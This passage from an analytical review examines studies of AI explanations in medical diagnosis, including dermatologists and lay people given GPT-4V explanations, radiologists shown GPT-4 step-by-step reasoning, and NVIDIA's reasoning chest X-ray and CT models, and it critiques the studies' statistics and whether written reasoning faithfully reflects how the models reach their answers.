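Explanations have helped specialists in a similar task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged possible melanomas with a model's predictions alone and with explanations added. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. An earlier study of the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and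 confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), describes the explanations as precise and specific to dermatology, and they largely agreed with the dermatologists' own. GPT-4V's bullet points were not tailored to dermatology in this way.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues report that wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. They attribute this resilience to the physicians' expertise, which Columbia DBMI describes as a "firewall".

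The physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen, though. Each received wrong advice on two or three photographs, about 380 cases in all. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have diagnosed about 44 of these correctly without help. In the other 340 or so, they could have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's without changing their accuracy.

The study's 623 lay participants had an easier task than the physicians, telling melanomas from harmless moles. They were right about 70% of the time without help, so their accuracy had much further to fall. Wrong advice lowered it by 14.6 points with the bare prediction and by 21.1 points with written reasons, a loss of between a fifth and a third of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same share of theirs, their accuracy would have fallen by only about three points. That is two or three answers in each of the four groups, too few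 to distinguish from chance.

Xu and colleagues also count participants as "deferential" if they got every case with wrong advice wrong. This measure has the same problem. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two such cases wrong, and a 69% chance of getting three wrong. So roughly three quarters of physicians who never looked at the advice would count as deferential, compared with only about 9% of lay people who ignored it.

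The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students to try to allow for its difficulty. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But students who were right 8% of the time without help, instead of 11.5%, would produce a gap of that size even if both groups ignored the model. Deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with, but this also follows partly from the definition, because less accurate people are more likely to get those few cases wrong.

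To test resistance properly, the researchers could count how often physicians added the model's wrong diagnosis to a list that didn't already include it. They collected the necessary answers, at least from the physicians who gave a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice.

When lay people had something to lose and the advice was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with written reasons and by 8.6 with the bare prediction. Written reasons also make the model's mistakes more persuasive, but given these effects, they are still the better choice for lay people as long as the model is right more than about 58% of the time.

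### Confidence that follows accuracy

Written reasons did appear to have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely related to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians thought harder because they were wary of the language model.

Judging by its published p-value, the higher correlation comes from about 26 data points, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers also report a better match with written reasons than with the other displays when the model was wrong, but that result is less reliable because physicians got so few of those cases right.

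A high correlation also doesn't mean that physicians are well calibrated. Suppose three physicians are 70%, 80% and 90% confident on average, and right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The correlation is 1, but each is overconfident by 50 percentage points. A colleague could use their confidence to decide which of the three to consult, but not to judge how likely a diagnosis is to be right.

Written reasons also raised physicians' confidence by 3.5 points, while the prediction alone did not clearly change it. The group given written reasons therefore gained the most confidence, even though its accuracy improved least.

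### Advice before or after the first diagnosis

Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order of the two judgments. Half of the participants gave a diagnosis, saw the advice and then answered again. The others answered with the advice visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone made two decisions per image, so neither group had an extra chance to think.

Seeing the advice first made no clear difference to the physicians' final accuracy, which differed from that of the others by about two points, with a margin of about seven points either way. The share of deferential physicians was higher when the advice came first, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, when the advice included written reasons.

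That increase has led to firm recommendations. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But with four displays and two orders, there were only about 19 physicians in each combination, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four people and could be chance. The increase also depends on the measure that labels most physicians deferential whatever they do. Among lay people, deference rose by 8.4 points on average, which could also be chance.

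In the study of heart sounds that Neely describes, however, when the advice was wrong, physicians who had formed their own view first did worse than those who saw the advice at once. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy only if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis. These findings are compatible with early advice having more influence. Whether that is good depends on how often the advice is right. In the skin study, the advice was right four times out of five, and physicians were already making too little use of it.

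Whatever its effect on accuracy, a recorded first diagnosis also lets a hospital see which diagnoses the software changed and check whether the changes were for the better.

### Radiologists given step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues tested written reasons on 101 US radiologists, with 13.6 years' experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis freely. The cases came from a series of puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three saw different kinds of output from GPT-4:

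- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each
- a diagnosis with a step-by-step account of the reasoning, known as a chain of thought

| | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
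| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists shown the model's step-by-step reasons did 7.2 points better than those shown a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors.

The last column doesn't support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis. But when right advice came with faulty reasons, they agreed with it 94% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 81% with a single diagnosis. The 94% is higher than the 91% for right advice with correct reasons, though radiologists who were checking the reasoning carefully should have been more hesitant when it was faulty. The case numbers are small, and the three outputs failed on different cases, but the step-by-step reasons seem to have persuaded radiologists more than they helped them detect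 errors.

Part of the 7.2 points also came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step. Radiologists agreed with correct advice about 90% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they were right at most about 70% of the time, because they followed it in about 30% of cases. One more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 would therefore have raised their average accuracy by between 1 and 4.5 points, even if the explanation had no effect.

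The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. They first looked only at cases in which the three outputs were all right or all wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with the list, and the effect of step-by-step reasons was not statistically significant. When they instead adjusted for whether the output was correct, the odds of a right answer were still 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis (interval 1.1 to 2.5). Spitzer and colleagues point out that the first method discards the cases in which the format mattered most. The second compares right and wrong advice across cases that also differ in difficulty. Twenty cases are too few for either method to settle the question.

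The distinction matters for verification, though a hospital choosing software might not care, because it would get the better diagnosis and the reasons together. In the skin study, all four groups saw predictions from the same model and only the explanation differed. The written reasons showed no benefit to physicians' accuracy.

More troubling, radiologists shown the list of five diagnoses accepted its first entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options feels complete, so readers stop looking for alternatives. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, so a developer could easily have expected this format to be the safest of the three.

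### Models that narrate their reading of a scan

Some newer radiology models write out a full reading, region by region, before they list their findings. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that NVIDIA built with several hospitals and research institutes. Tested alone, it identified five common findings better than several competing models, with an average F1 score of 60.6, compared with 49.9 for the best of the others. The researchers scored only the final list, not the reasoning.

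They also compared the full reasoning with a bare list of findings in a reader study. Two radiologists read ten X-rays, eight of them abnormal. For each X-ray, the radiologists first dictated a report without help, then looked at the list, and then saw the full reasoning with a draft report they could copy and edit.

The radiologists preferred the full reasoning to the bare list. They mostly agreed that the reasoning improved their final decision and disagreed that the list did. They also said more firmly that they would re-examine an X-ray if the full reasoning contradicted them. Reports on abnormal X-rays took about 2.5 minutes with the full reasoning and 5.5 minutes without AI. For normal X-rays, the times were nearly the same.

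None of this measures whether the radiologists became more accurate. The time saving may also have little to do with the reasoning, since only the full version included a draft report, and the radiologists were by then seeing the same X-ray for the third time. They also agreed that the AI "did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions", but they could judge that only if they knew the right diagnosis, and a radiologist whom the AI had misled would probably say the same.

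In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to CT scans of the chest and abdomen. In a preliminary study, expert radiologists rated the model favourably for confidence, and the average reported time for reading and reporting fell by half. Again, these results are opinions and reported times, and the paper's accuracy figures, such as an AUROC of 0.87 on chest CT, are for the model alone.

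Wagner and Schlippe's survey suggests why ratings are a poor substitute for a test of accuracy. Its 33 participants, about four of them radiologists and five still medical students, rated eight explanation types and a diagnosis with no explanation. They gave a written report 3.2 out of 5 for completeness, a heat map 2.0 and no explanation 1.9. A box with a report was the overall favourite and scored 3.9 for completeness, yet 32% of the diagnoses made with it were false and another 20% were partly false.

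The survey's finding that half of the participants trusted false diagnoses calls for caution, because half of the diagnoses in the survey were deliberately wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and most participants had little or no experience with diagnostic AI. The survey also doesn't establish how many participants would have made the same mistakes without AI, so it can't show that explanations caused them. However, it shows that people can rate an explanation highly and still fail to use it to catch errors.

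In one of the survey's sample displays, the stated diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung in which the tissue loses its air. The report underneath describes a small pneumothorax, which is air outside the lung, and calls the lungs "otherwise clear". A doctor who read both would see that the report doesn't match the diagnosis.

### Why a fluent reason need not be the model's reason

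In the skin study, one network made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave that diagnosis and the photograph to GPT-4V and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the network had reached its answer, so its explanations could not describe the network's reasoning. It would have written much the same bullet points if the diagnosis had been chosen at random. These explanations would completely fail the test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to heat maps, which replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes, because they depend only on the image and the name of the disease.

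Written explanations can still sound convincing, and each statement in them may even be true. The network classified one unusual-looking but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can also be asymmetrical. The prompt instructed GPT-4V to give only reasons in favour of the diagnosis, so the lay reader never saw the case against it.

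A convincing reason of this kind is weaker evidence for a diagnosis if the language model can often find one for wrong diagnoses too. The method for combining odds from the chest X-ray experiment shows how much it should change a doctor's mind. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and GPT-4V can find convincing reasons for 95% of the network's right diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones. Convincing reasons then multiply the odds by 95 ÷ 90, or 1.06, and the probability that the diagnosis is right rises from 80% to 81%. If GPT-4V could find convincing reasons for only 30% of the wrong diagnoses, the probability would rise to 93%.

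When a language model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can influence the diagnosis, because each new piece of text depends on everything before it. But the model also has the image throughout, so it may be likely to give a particular diagnosis from the start and write reasoning that leads to it.

NVIDIA's training method for the X-ray model gives it little reason to do otherwise. The developers first collected spoken commentary from radiologists on 100 X-rays. They then had a language model rewrite 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. In those rewritten texts the conclusion came first and the "reasoning" was composed around it, and the X-ray model learned to imitate them. In a second stage, the developers rewarded the model for each answer as follows:

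reward = overlap × format + length penalty

The overlap is the number of findings on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the correct findings are a collapsed lung, fluid and an enlarged heart, and the model lists fluid, an enlarged heart and pneumonia, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The format term is 1 if the output has the required sections and 0 if not. The length penalty applies to outputs under 400 tokens (words or parts of words). For example, an output of 300 tokens loses 0.25. None of the terms measures whether the reasoning is true or whether the model used it.

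The developers added the length penalty because the model otherwise soon learned to cut its reasoning short once its list of findings was right. It evidently did not need the full account to reach the answer. Much of the text a radiologist sees is there because the training required a minimum length. Some of the remaining text may still affect the answer. GPT-4's accuracy improved slightly when it reasoned step by step, which is weak evidence that this can happen.

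In 2025, Myronenko and colleagues wrote that the model's reasoning reveals "why a conclusion was reached". In their more careful 2026 paper, they state that a plausible explanation does not by itself show that it reflects the model's internal computation, and they treat the text as something for a radiologist to review alongside the scan. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that unfaithful explanations do little to help check a model's reasoning.

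Developers could test for this by editing the reasoning. If they delete the sentence about fluid in the chest, or change "enlarged heart" to "normal heart", and the model still gives the same list of findings, it was not relying on those words. The test needs no radiologists, and developers could repeat it on thousands of scans.

A radiologist can also get some use from an unfaithful explanation by treating it as a set of claims about the patient. If it mentions "fluid at the base of the left lung", the radiologist can look for the fluid on the X-ray, whatever the model's real reason was. Other claims only look checkable. In one case from the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, surgeons had removed a patient's eye partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, but the case description did not give the result. GPT-4 listed the operation under the heading "Pathological Confirmation" and correctly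 diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A hurried reader could easily take that heading to mean that a laboratory had confirmed the cancer.
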